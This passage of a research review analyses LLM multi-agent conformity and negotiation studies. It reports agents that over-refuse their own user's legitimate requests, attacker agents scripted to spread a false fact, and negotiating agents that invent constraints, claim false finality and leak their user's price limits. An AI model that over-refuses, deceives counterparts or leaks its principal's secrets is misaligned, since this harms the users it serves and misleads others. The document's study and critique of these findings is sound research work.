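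Human groups can be just as stuck in laboratory experiments. In *Everybody's Doing It* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2016), 322 people chose between two doors for 50 rounds, in groups of six or eleven. Door A paid more at first and Door B paid more later. Each person saw only their own values for the doors. They also gained points for every group member who made the same choice and lost points for every one who didn't.

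In the groups of six with strong social incentives, each member gained 16 points for every match with another member and lost 16 for every mismatch. A member who chose Door A with everyone else gained 80 points, while one who alone chose Door B lost 80. This 160-point difference is far larger than Door A's initial advantage of about 60. None of the 15 groups with strong incentives had switched to Door B by the last round, compared with 8 of the 15 groups whose social incentives were half as large.

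Smerdon and colleagues then let eight more groups of six, with the strong incentives, post their intentions anonymously before each choice, and all eight groups switched. The posts weren't binding, and every participant went against their own at least once, but participants could learn from them that others wanted to change too. So human norms can be very stable or very fragile, depending on what people know about each other. YS's single dissenter provides much less information than a board showing the whole group's intentions.

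The cost of dissent matters even when nobody is mistaken about the others. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 people, mostly in groups of 20, the size of YS's groups. Participants knew how everyone's preferences were shifting from blue to green, but paid a penalty for failing to match a randomly assigned partner. In their model, the share of people who must defect before the rest have an incentive to follow is

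tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

where b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty for a mismatch. If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, the threshold is 43%. If it is 40%, the threshold falls to 30%. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would switch when the threshold was below about 35%, and their model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and stayed with the worse colour.

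One dissenter in a group of 20 is 5% of the group, well below either threshold. YS's scenarios also don't specify the benefit or penalty for speaking up, so we can't calculate how often a cascade should happen. A rate of 9% might be too low for a harmless argument about leaf blowers and too high for a meeting where critics could lose their jobs.

LLM groups aren't always stable either. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a committed minority tried to replace a name that a population of agents had agreed on. To succeed, the minority had to make up only 2% of the population with one Llama model, but 67% with another. The claim that simulated norms are too stable is therefore plausible for Kimi, which ignored every message, but YS's experiment can't show that it holds for LLM agents in general. Running people through the same scenarios, or LLM agents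 through the door game, would provide the missing comparison between people and LLM agents.

### Minority opinions in a series of film ratings

In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the majority look even larger, which silences more people. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for this process among 100 agents that rated the same film from 1 to 10, one after another.

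The study used GPT-4o mini and several small open models. It varied whether agents had different personas and whether they saw the average of the earlier ratings. Each series began with ten random ratings. Ratings of 6 or more counted as positive, and the study tracked the share of ratings on the majority's side.

| Different personas | Average rating shown | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opinions start out mixed, then the early majority grows and later ratings cluster together |
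| No | Yes | One side leads from the start and its share hardly changes |
| Yes | No | Opinions stay mixed |
| No | No | Ratings are almost uniform, and positive in the example shown |

Minority views therefore faded only when agents had both different starting points and information about the group. Without personas, few agents held minority views in the first place. These agents had no instruction to fit in, which supports YS's claim that a group can converge without one.

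However, one of the statistics is misleading. Zhong and colleagues use a rank correlation near 1 as evidence that the majority keeps growing, but they also get values near 1 when agents have no personas and the majority's share barely changes. This correlation is undefined for a series that never changes, and their formula gives 1 if the software ranks equal values in order of appearance. A second test, which counts how often the majority's share is higher at a later point than at an earlier one, gives better evidence. Its result stays near zero for the unchanging series and tends to be positive when agents have both personas and the average.

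The experiment also doesn't measure silence, because every agent has to give a rating. The prompt shows the earlier ratings as "Movie average rating", without mentioning other agents, so a model might interpret the number as a film website's score. Someone who hasn't seen a film could sensibly lower their rating after learning that the average is 3. The experiment doesn't include a private question afterwards, so we can't tell whether the agents hid their opinions or changed them. Comparing their ratings with those the same personas gave without seeing the average could at least show which agents' ratings changed.

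In *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents debate a solar panel mandate in a simulated town hall and can stay silent. Before each turn, every agent rates how hostile the climate of opinion seems and how risky it would be to speak. When the average of these two ratings rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the odds that the agent wanted to speak fell by about three quarters.

This matches Noelle-Neumann's theory, but the questions put to the agent were based on the same theory. The agent fills in a field called "perceived isolation risk" and then picks a response strategy from a list that includes "withhold". A model that has just rated speaking as risky will tend to choose silence to stay consistent. A stronger test would leave out these ratings, change only how many of the other agents disagree with the agent, and count how often it speaks.

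## Factual discussions in which private answers and public statements differ

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether a group loses knowledge that its members had, and whether the loss shows in their private answers or only in their public statements. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called Phantom-Bench, with 480 cases in areas such as banking, content moderation and workplace safety. In one case, a new cryptocurrency client wants to transfer $5 million through several new anonymous wallets and gives only a vague explanation. The bank can let the transfer proceed, block it or send it for review. Review is correct because the bank's policy requires extra checks on such transfers.

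Four agents running on the same model first decide alone. Each then sees comments attributed to the other agents, such as a remark that the client provided all the required documents. The comments hint at a wrong answer (in this example, "proceed") without stating a vote. The agent makes a public decision and guesses what the others privately think. Finally, it also sees the others' real decisions from the first step and decides again.

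Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 77.6% of the time when answering alone, 61.2% after the comments and 78.2% after seeing the private votes. The comments changed about 350 of its 1,920 decisions from right to wrong and about 40 from wrong to right. In 15.4% of the cases, at least three of the four agents were right when answering alone and at most one was right in public.

One control condition replaces the comments with neutral remarks, and another replaces them with a statement that a majority supports the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in each condition for four of the nine models, and how often agents misjudged the majority among the others' private answers.

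| Model | Alone | Hinting comments | Private votes shown | Neutral comments | Majority stated | Wrong guesses about peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 77.1% | 49.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 34.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 72.8% | 26.1% | 55.6% |

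Llama did slightly worse with neutral comments than with hints, so its drop seems to come from having comments in the prompt at all. The hints clearly affected the other three models.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues compare the result to pluralistic ignorance and suggest that agents may follow mistaken beliefs about their peers' views. The evidence for that link is weak. Gemini 3.5 Flash predicted that its peers favoured the hinted answer in 65.8% of decisions but chose that answer in only 19.9%. So in at least 46% of decisions, it predicted that the group favoured the hinted answer but chose a different one. Of the nine models, Gemini misjudged its peers most often and Qwen2.5 7B least often, yet Qwen switched from a correct answer to the hinted one in 42.2% of decisions and Gemini in 11.2%.

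The wrong guesses are also weak evidence of how well agents understand each other, because the agents didn't write the comments. The benchmark's creators scripted the comments to suggest the wrong answer and prompted agents to guess "based only on their public comments", so an agent that names the suggested answer is interpreting the comments reasonably. Having each agent write its own comment after deciding would show whether agents mislead each other.

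### Whether the recovery is conformity too

The private votes correct an agent's beliefs about what its peers think, but they also give it three answers that are usually right. An agent that copied the majority would therefore recover its accuracy too. All four agents run on the same model, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed when alone, an agent would score exactly 77.6% whether it copied the others or repeated its own first answer. Gemini's 78.2% is consistent with either explanation.

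Gemini recovered 94.6% of the correct answers it had lost after the comments. This figure covers only agents that had answered correctly on their own, and their peers were probably right too. Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't separately report the informative cases, where one agent was right and the other three were wrong. They acknowledge that corrected beliefs may not explain the whole recovery.

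Another experiment makes copying a more plausible explanation. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents four peer answers and varied how many were correct. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A model that follows its peers this closely would regain accuracy in Phantom-Bench without inferring what anyone believes. To separate the explanations, experimenters could tell agents that the comments don't reflect the private votes, without revealing the votes. If accuracy still recovered, misjudging the peers' beliefs would be the more likely cause of the original drop.

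Agents also change some answers without seeing their peers' answers, as Hu and Qu's double-checking baseline showed. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer a set of questions and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the copy could see its peers' answers.

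### A false answer that spreads in private

Phantom-Bench collects one public decision, whereas *Believed but Not Said*, by Huang and colleagues, tracks private answers and public statements throughout a conversation. Ten agents spend 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. Either one or three of them have instructions to keep asserting a false answer. The others don't know this and have no instructions to check facts. After each round, each of these other agents answers the question privately, and a separate model labels its public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim.

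The experiment used six models and 143 questions. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Across all turns after the claim had come up, ordinary agents facing three attackers gave the false answer in private 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in public 19.7% of the time.

One agent, Grace, privately said that van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, the false answer. In the chat, she noted how many others had encountered Amsterdam, the true answer, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. When agents privately gave the false answer, 34% of their messages endorsed it, 37% ignored it, 21% hedged and 7% rejected it.

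This pattern is the reverse of simple compliance and is closer to what Moscovici expected of a consistent minority. Simple compliance almost never happened. Agents that privately held the true answer publicly endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns.

This result also differs from what Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found when agents could please a sponsor by agreeing. Those agents changed their public position but often kept their own view in private. The incentives may explain the difference. A sponsor's favour gives an agent a reason to say it agrees, even if it doesn't. Nobody in the factual chat rewarded agreement, but a confident claim about a painter's birthplace gives an agent a reason to believe the claim.

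But the two experiments also differ in how they collect answers. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues required a choice in both channels, while Huang and colleagues required one only in private. Their chat prompt invites agents to compare views and ask questions, so an agent can be convinced and never say so. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the claim in 61.9% of their turns, far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it. The open format therefore can't easily explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it. Requiring a short answer with every public message would show how much of the gap is due to the format.

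The timing of the private question explains little of the gap between private answers and public statements. An agent might speak while it still holds the true answer, then change its mind before it is asked privately. To rule this out, the researchers compared the first speaker's message in each round with the private answer that agent gave just before the round. These agents gave the false answer in private 50.7% of the time and endorsed it in 19.8% of their messages.

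Having more honest peers helped only a little on average. On a smaller set of questions, 45.6% of agents ended with the false answer when alone with an attacker, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten with one attacker. The larger group lowered this rate from 83.3% to 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it from 46.7% to 70.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Ordinary agents may also spread the false answer. An agent's chance of adopting it in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent held it to 66% when five or more did. However, the model is probably easy to persuade on any question where five agents have already given way, so some of this increase would appear even if the agents had no effect on each other. Agents also gave up facts they already knew. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Hy3 each knew 85% of the facts beforehand, but with three attackers, GPT-OSS-120B gave up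 80% of those facts and Hy3 gave up 25%.

### What the private question measures

The private prompt includes an instruction to answer from "your knowledge and what was discussed", so a false answer could be a summary of the chat. To test this, Huang and colleagues took saved conversations with three attackers and asked the same agents again in different words.

| Question | Agents giving the false answer at the end |
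|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% |
| What the agent itself believes | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages not marked as its own | 53.9% |
| What the group mainly concluded | 61.5% |

When asked for their own belief, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which messages were theirs made almost no difference, so they weren't just staying consistent with their earlier statements. They could also distinguish their own belief from the group's conclusion, since in 13.7% of cases an agent gave the true answer as its own while reporting that the group had settled on the false one.

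The original probe therefore measures more than a summary, but its wording still matters for some models. Asking for the agent's own belief lowered the rate from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The result also depends on the conversation being in the prompt, because the discussion doesn't change the model's weights. The same model would probably give its original answer in a new conversation. The agents give the adopted answer with these messages in view, which is what matters if a system collects their votes at that point.

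Another way to test a stated belief is to see whether it accounts for what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate prompt, for a decision about the patient. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability helped predict the true diagnosis, though only a little for the strongest models, so the stated probabilities didn't contain everything the models had used.

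Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked 16 questions about each case and tried to explain all the responses with a single number, the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. A single private answer is therefore probably a poorer measure of belief in the small models that conformity researchers often use. But neither experiment put the models under peer pressure. Researchers could ask agents in a version of the chat to bet on the answer or use it in a later task, and check whether they act on the false answer.

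Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activations instead. They used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as naming the country where a person was born, where the unspoken step is the city. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong country. When agents switched to that country, the researchers checked whether the agents' activations still pointed to the original city. In three of four models, that city ranked among the 100 strongest candidate words 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated city did.

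An agent can therefore state the majority's answer while still working out a step towards its own. This doesn't show that it believes its original answer, since a model can work out the city just by reading the question. A missing signal doesn't show that the agent has been persuaded, either. The signal nearly vanished in three of the models when a coordinator told agents which answer to report, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

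Ni and Zou also tested whether agents conform less when they can see their own earlier answer, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did after writing theirs down. Hiding that answer raised the share of agents that conformed from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5 4B, from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6 27B and from 25% to 36% for Gemma 4 E4B, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When a correct minority can win

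If agents sometimes hide or lose correct answers, a discussion could leave a group worse off than a simple vote. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, give a mathematical account of when this happens. Each agent in their model has a private belief and makes a public statement, both either right or wrong. In every round it sees some of the others' statements. If most of them contradict its belief, one of two things happens:

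- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer in private with probability a, the internalisation rate.
- Otherwise it states its own belief. It may then reconsider, with a probability equal to ρ times the share of the visible statements that disagree with it. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r.

Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong, so each of the few correct agents faces a unanimous wrong majority. A correct agent stays silent and is converted with probability c × a. If it speaks, with probability 1 − c, it wins over ρr other agents on average, but has a ρ(1 − r) chance of talking itself out of the right answer. The difference between these is the net correction rate:

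γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

The correct minority grows when (1 − c) × γ is larger than c × a. Solving for c gives the threshold:

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the net correction rate is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. A small correct minority can take over if agents withhold dissent less than 55% of the time, but it dies out if they withhold it more often. If a rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 40%. If a is zero, the threshold is 100%, because agents who stay silent but keep their beliefs can still speak up later. If reconsidering is no more accurate than chance, the threshold is zero and speaking up doesn't help.

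The researchers estimated these rates for nine LLMs on a hiring task in which five agents choose between two candidates by counting favourable findings. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate. Up to three agents have four private findings for the stronger candidate, so they count five against four and choose the stronger candidate. The rest have only two, so they count four against three and choose the weaker one. If the agents shared everything, the stronger candidate would always win.

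In each of three rounds, an agent publicly names a candidate and can share one finding. It gives its private choice in response to a separate prompt. Some teams were told that a lone correct dissent is worth more than agreement, some were told neither this nor anything about cohesion, and some were told to value cohesion. Agents withheld dissent more when the instructions put more weight on agreement. As the theory predicts, the further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less accuracy it gained from discussion. The same relationship appeared on two of three other benchmarks.

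### Why speaking up may not be enough

Mansuri and colleagues then set the withholding rate directly for four LLMs. When they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they instead replaced each public answer with the agent's private one, so that no agent could hide dissent, the gain increased only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones.

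The models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but still stayed above their thresholds, because they also readily adopted the majority's answer in private. They tended to share findings that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o mini shared the decisive findings more often but used them less well. An instruction to voice disagreement may therefore add a dissenting vote without the evidence needed to persuade others.

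Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested both ways (reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it ran at its lowest reasoning setting). Withholding didn't change consistently, but internalisation fell or stayed about the same, and the net correction rate rose. Less internalisation and more correction raise the threshold, so a team can recover even if more of its agents stay silent.

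This result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general. The wrong candidate has the initial majority in three quarters of cases, so almost any tendency to change answers will look useful. Five agents voting by coin toss would choose the right candidate half the time, while the vote before discussion does so only a quarter of the time. Some of the gain without reasoning could come from less stable answers. Comparing the two settings on cases where the initial majority was right would help to test this.

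"Withholding" is also defined more broadly in the data than in the theory. An agent counts as withholding if it privately disagreed with the majority in the previous round and now states the majority's answer. If an agent saw a new finding, changed its mind and honestly said so, the researchers would count that as withholding followed by internalisation. This may describe much of the data for the reasoning models, because in most such rounds both the shared evidence and the agent's new private answer favoured the majority. Concealed disagreement appeared mainly in GPT-4o mini and in teams told to value cohesion.

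The internalisation rate also depends on how the experimenters ask for the private answer. An agent that gives its private and public answers in one reply more often reports a private disagreement, which counts as hidden dissent. When asked for the two answers separately, it more often gives the majority's answer both times. The estimated threshold can therefore change even when the discussion is the same.

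The link between dissent and correction is uncertain too. Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the amount of dissent that agents had supposedly seen and found that reconsideration rose in proportion to real dissent in only a minority of settings. The model also predicts too few recoveries from a wrong majority, because it doesn't account for newly shared facts changing agents' minds. The model seems more useful for ranking teams than for predicting whether a particular team will get an answer right.

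### What a transcript can reveal

A transcript shows which findings the agents shared. In the hiring task, teams almost never chose correctly unless the shared findings were enough to identify the better candidate. A reader who knows which findings each agent had can therefore spot a discussion that is likely to fail, without knowing what any agent believes.

Agents that publicly endorse a false claim are also more likely to adopt it privately. Huang and colleagues studied agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave it as their private answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. The endorsement may not have caused the change, since an agent that was already wavering would be more likely to do both. Someone monitoring only endorsements would miss about two thirds of the turns in which an agent privately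 gave the false answer. They would also have to act early, because about 80% of the eventual conversions had happened by the fourth round.

A developer can't tell from an agent's words alone whether it was persuaded, was only complying, or would have changed its answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, the developer would need the agent's answer before the discussion, an answer from a copy that reconsidered without seeing any peers, and the agent's private answer afterwards.

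Collecting hidden answers doesn't guarantee better decisions. In free debates between three copies of a model, Ni and Zou inferred each agent's preferred answer from its activations and took a vote on those answers. After the first round, that vote was no more accurate than a vote on what the agents had said, and for Qwen3.5 4B it was less accurate (71% against 76%). Hao and colleagues found that a vote among GPT-4o agents was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had read each other's reasoning or had only reconsidered alone, but exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens.

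## Revealing and concealing preferences in bargaining and matching markets

Agents in a discussion may hide their views to please the group. In a bargain, they also have reason to hide their preferences because the other side can use what it learns. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a laptop that the seller would sell for as little as $400. The seller can add express delivery, worth $90 to the buyer at a cost of $20, and a warranty, worth $30 to the buyer at a cost of $70. A deal with both extras creates a joint gain of $630. If the buyer reveals that it cares about delivery but cares little about the warranty, they can drop the warranty and raise the gain to $670.

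If the buyer also reveals that $1,090 is the most it would pay for the laptop with delivery, the seller can ask for $1,080. The joint gain is still $670, but the buyer keeps only $10, compared with $335 under an even split. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls these two uses of information value discovery and value capture. One fact can serve both, since a seller who knows that delivery matters to the buyer can also charge more for it.

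An agent that trades for a user needs to know the user's price limit to decide when to accept an offer, but that limit is also what it most needs to hide from the other side. Erdogan and colleagues describe one example, Project Deal, in which about seventy Anthropic employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

### Buyers who know more than sellers

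In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied negotiations in which the buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Each unit costs $30 to make and retails for $60. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a message attached, for up to ten rounds. The prompt also gives each side's patience, expressed as the fraction of its profit that remains after each round of delay. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides of 240 negotiations.

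A buyer with high demand may gain by pretending that demand is low. The best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low, which creates joint gains of about $2,161 and $961. Suppose the buyer always gets a share s of the gain that the seller believes is available. An honest buyer with high demand earns 2,161s. One that pretends gets only 40 units, but it will almost certainly sell them all for $2,400. It pays the seller's costs of $1,200 plus the seller's share of the smaller gain, so its profit is

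2,400 − 1,200 − 961(1 − s) = 239 + 961s

This is more than 2,161s only when s is below about 20%. Pretending therefore benefits a buyer in a weak position, such as an impatient buyer facing a patient seller. In Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, that buyer should get about 13%.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the buyers' messages by what they conveyed about demand. The table gives the average share of a buyer's messages in each category.

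| What the message conveys | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, stated directly | 27.2% | 21.3% |
| The truth, implied | 21.0% | 30.8% |
| A false impression | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Nothing about demand | 47.8% | 46.5% |

Deceptive messages were rare, but they came more often from high-demand buyers, who had a reason to send them. When the classifier's input also included the buyers' private reasoning, it labeled 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns as posing as the other type, compared with 1.3% of low-demand buyers' turns. Some buyers may have posed by ordering less or staying vague instead of making a false statement.

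High-demand and low-demand buyers kept silent about equally often, so silence gave the seller almost no information. A seller might still suspect that a silent buyer has high demand, since low-demand buyers benefit from being recognised. Sellers could learn much more from the orders. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so most of them revealed their demand whatever they wrote in the message.

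Patience had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 9.2% of turns when they were impatient and the seller was patient, and in 17.8% when both were patient. Liang and Xu count this as a failure to respond to the incentive. However, LLM sellers bargained less hard than the benchmark assumes, and impatient buyers kept about 40% of the gain, well above the 20% threshold. These buyers therefore probably lost little by being honest, whether or not they realized it.

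### What private reasoning shows about intent

Liang and Xu also had a model compare the public messages of buyers and sellers with their private reasoning. Across 13,023 turns, it found four kinds of mismatch:

- **Fairness claims (56.5% of turns):** The agent appeals to fairness in public but considers only its own interest in private.
- **Hidden profit (14.1%):** The agent presents terms as barely acceptable when its reasoning shows a large gain.
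- **False constraints (9.4%):** The agent claims a limit that doesn't exist.
- **False finality (0.7%):** The agent calls an offer final while planning to continue.

The most common mismatch, in which an agent calls an offer fair but chose it for profit, is the weakest evidence of deception. An offer chosen for profit can still be fair, and calling it fair isn't a claim to be selfless. An agent comes closer to lying when it invents a constraint or falsely says an offer is final, because it asserts something that contradicts its own reasoning. Some misleading claims can be checked without reading the agent's reasoning. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%.

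Private reasoning is most useful for telling lies from mistakes. One seller in the supply-chain experiment offered 45 units for $900 and said this covered its costs, which were actually $1,350. The seller would have lost $450 on the sale, so it had almost certainly miscalculated. If its private reasoning had contained the correct figure, a mistake would be a much less likely explanation.

Even then, the reasoning wouldn't prove that a plan to deceive produced the message. Models often leave influences out of their explanations, as Weng and colleagues found when they asked models why they had conformed. As with off-the-record questions, a request for private thoughts may lead a model to play a cunning character. Experimenters could test for intent by changing the profit figure in the reasoning before the model writes its message. If the model claims thin margins only when the figure is large,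 it is probably trying to conceal the profit. Liang and Xu did not validate the labels with human readers, and they describe the rates as exploratory.

The conversation did affect how agents divided the gain. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share that GPT-5-mini buyers kept rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's two stronger models, the split shifted towards sellers instead. Being able to talk therefore doesn't consistently help the side with the secret.

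### Knowing the other side's priorities

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted and tested whether they benefited from knowing, whereas sellers in the supply-chain experiment had to guess the buyer's secret. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, delivery date and warranty. Each had its own randomly drawn priorities. An informed agent also saw the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible.

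The next table gives the average result for each side, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible contract. Cosentino and colleagues' averages appear to cover only completed deals, so the last two columns include each failed negotiation as a zero.

| Who is informed | Buyer, completed deals | Seller, completed deals | No deal | Buyer, all | Seller, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
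| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Informing the buyer barely helped the buyer. Informing the seller made the seller's results worse and helped the buyer, but the buyer's benefit disappeared when failed negotiations were included. The extra failures could be due to chance, since there were only 100 negotiations per condition. When both sides were informed, their combined result improved slightly, so the information helped them find value together but not capture more of it for themselves.

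The agents seemed to understand the lists, since by halfway through a negotiation more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their reasoning were correct. But when agents moved an offer towards what the other side wanted, they usually didn't gain on their own priorities in return. Sellers were especially accommodating. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers got their choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model of car or the interior got about the same price as those who didn't.

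Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This did not bring informed agents closer to an efficient deal, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. Each offer could look sensible by itself but not fit the previous one.

Across 123 sales of one type of car, the final price correlated much more strongly with the first price proposed than with how much either agent cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the opening offer anchored the negotiation, but something else could have influenced both prices. Assigning the first price at random would show how much it affects the final price. The weak correlation with the agents' priorities is less surprising given that price made up only 17% of what buyers cared about.

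### Rankings or exact values

Cosentino and colleagues' result can't show what agents would do if they knew a price limit, because a list of priorities doesn't include one. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by varying how much ten models knew in three kinds of market. Copies of the same model played all the roles. In the trading game, two agents exchange two goods. Under "least" information, each agent knows only what the goods are worth to itself. "Coarse" information adds which good the other agent values more, and "full" information adds the other agent's exact values. The auctions have three buyers and three sellers, and coarse information there ranks the buyers' values and the sellers' costs.

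The table shows the gains that agents achieved as a share of the maximum possible.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
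| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the trading game, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had plenty of room to find better exchanges. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already near the maximum, so more information could hardly help them find better exchanges, but they could still use it to compete over how the gains were split. In markets that gave the agent moving second more opportunity to do this, full information raised the second mover's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered its partner's by 22.5 for GPT-6 Sol. With ten goods, good exchanges were harder to find, and full information raised GPT-5.1's result from 63.8% to 80.4%.

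In the auctions, everyone names one price at the same time, so no one can correct a greedy offer. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid $45 and the seller may ask for $75. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of $40. Full information led sellers to ask for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers to bid further below their values in all but one.

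In the third market, a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of one item. Coarse information tells them only whether a profitable deal exists. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal at price p, where v is the buyer's value and c the seller's cost, as

4(v − p)(p − c) ÷ (v − c)²

Agreements are scored on how evenly they split the gain. An even split scores 1, and a split of 94% to 6% scores about 0.23. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but cut the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. With two messages, which allow one offer and one reply, a GPT-5.1 seller that made the offer took 97.3% of the gain under full information and 68.8% under coarse information. Longer conversations made the splits more even for several models, though Grok 4.7's stayed uneven.

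So at least some models exploit exact values, even though Qwen3-235B gained little from a list of priorities. The timing of offers also matters, because an informed agent that moves second can still end up with less than its uninformed partner. A market designer might therefore give the exact values to neither side. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the values to a mediator who proposed the trade with the largest total gain, agents achieved nearly all of that gain.

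### Agents that give away their user's position

Market designers can restrict what an agent learns from the market, but they can't stop it from revealing what its user has told it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, test this with cases such as the sale of a used car. The owner asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent not to reveal this minimum or that she is motivated to sell. The agent can fail by naming the $12,000 when the buyer asks for the lowest price, by accepting $11,500 under pressure, or by remarking that the owner seems "pretty motivated", which reveals her weak position without giving a number.

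Li and Shi also count it as a failure if the agent refuses a reasonable request from its own user, such as summarising her notes about the sale. Of 13 models, nine failed in at most 19.5% of runs and three in at least 53.6%. The three worst models refused or missed legitimate requests in 67% of runs. They leaked information in only 3%, compared with 12% for the nine best, so a test that measured only leaks would have ranked them highest.

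Telling agents to keep secrets doesn't fully solve the problem. *MAGPIE* (2025) compares two conditions. In one, agents are told exactly which facts are private and what the penalty is for disclosing them. In the other, they have to infer this from context. Li and Shi report that the *MAGPIE* agents leaked a great deal even with explicit instructions. In Li and Shi's own experiments, a prompt with seven rules about loyalty and a method of training small models both changed the balance between leaking and refusing, but neither achieved low rates of both. They believe this is a structural limit.

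Results from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, suggest that the limit may be less firm. In their tests, an opponent model reads only the conversation and tries to reconstruct the user's secrets. The leakage score is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the importance of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how far the opponent can recover it, from 0 to 1. If an agent fully exposes a price limit with weight 3 but protects a moving date with weight 1, L is 3/4. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had an average leakage of 37%. Even GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

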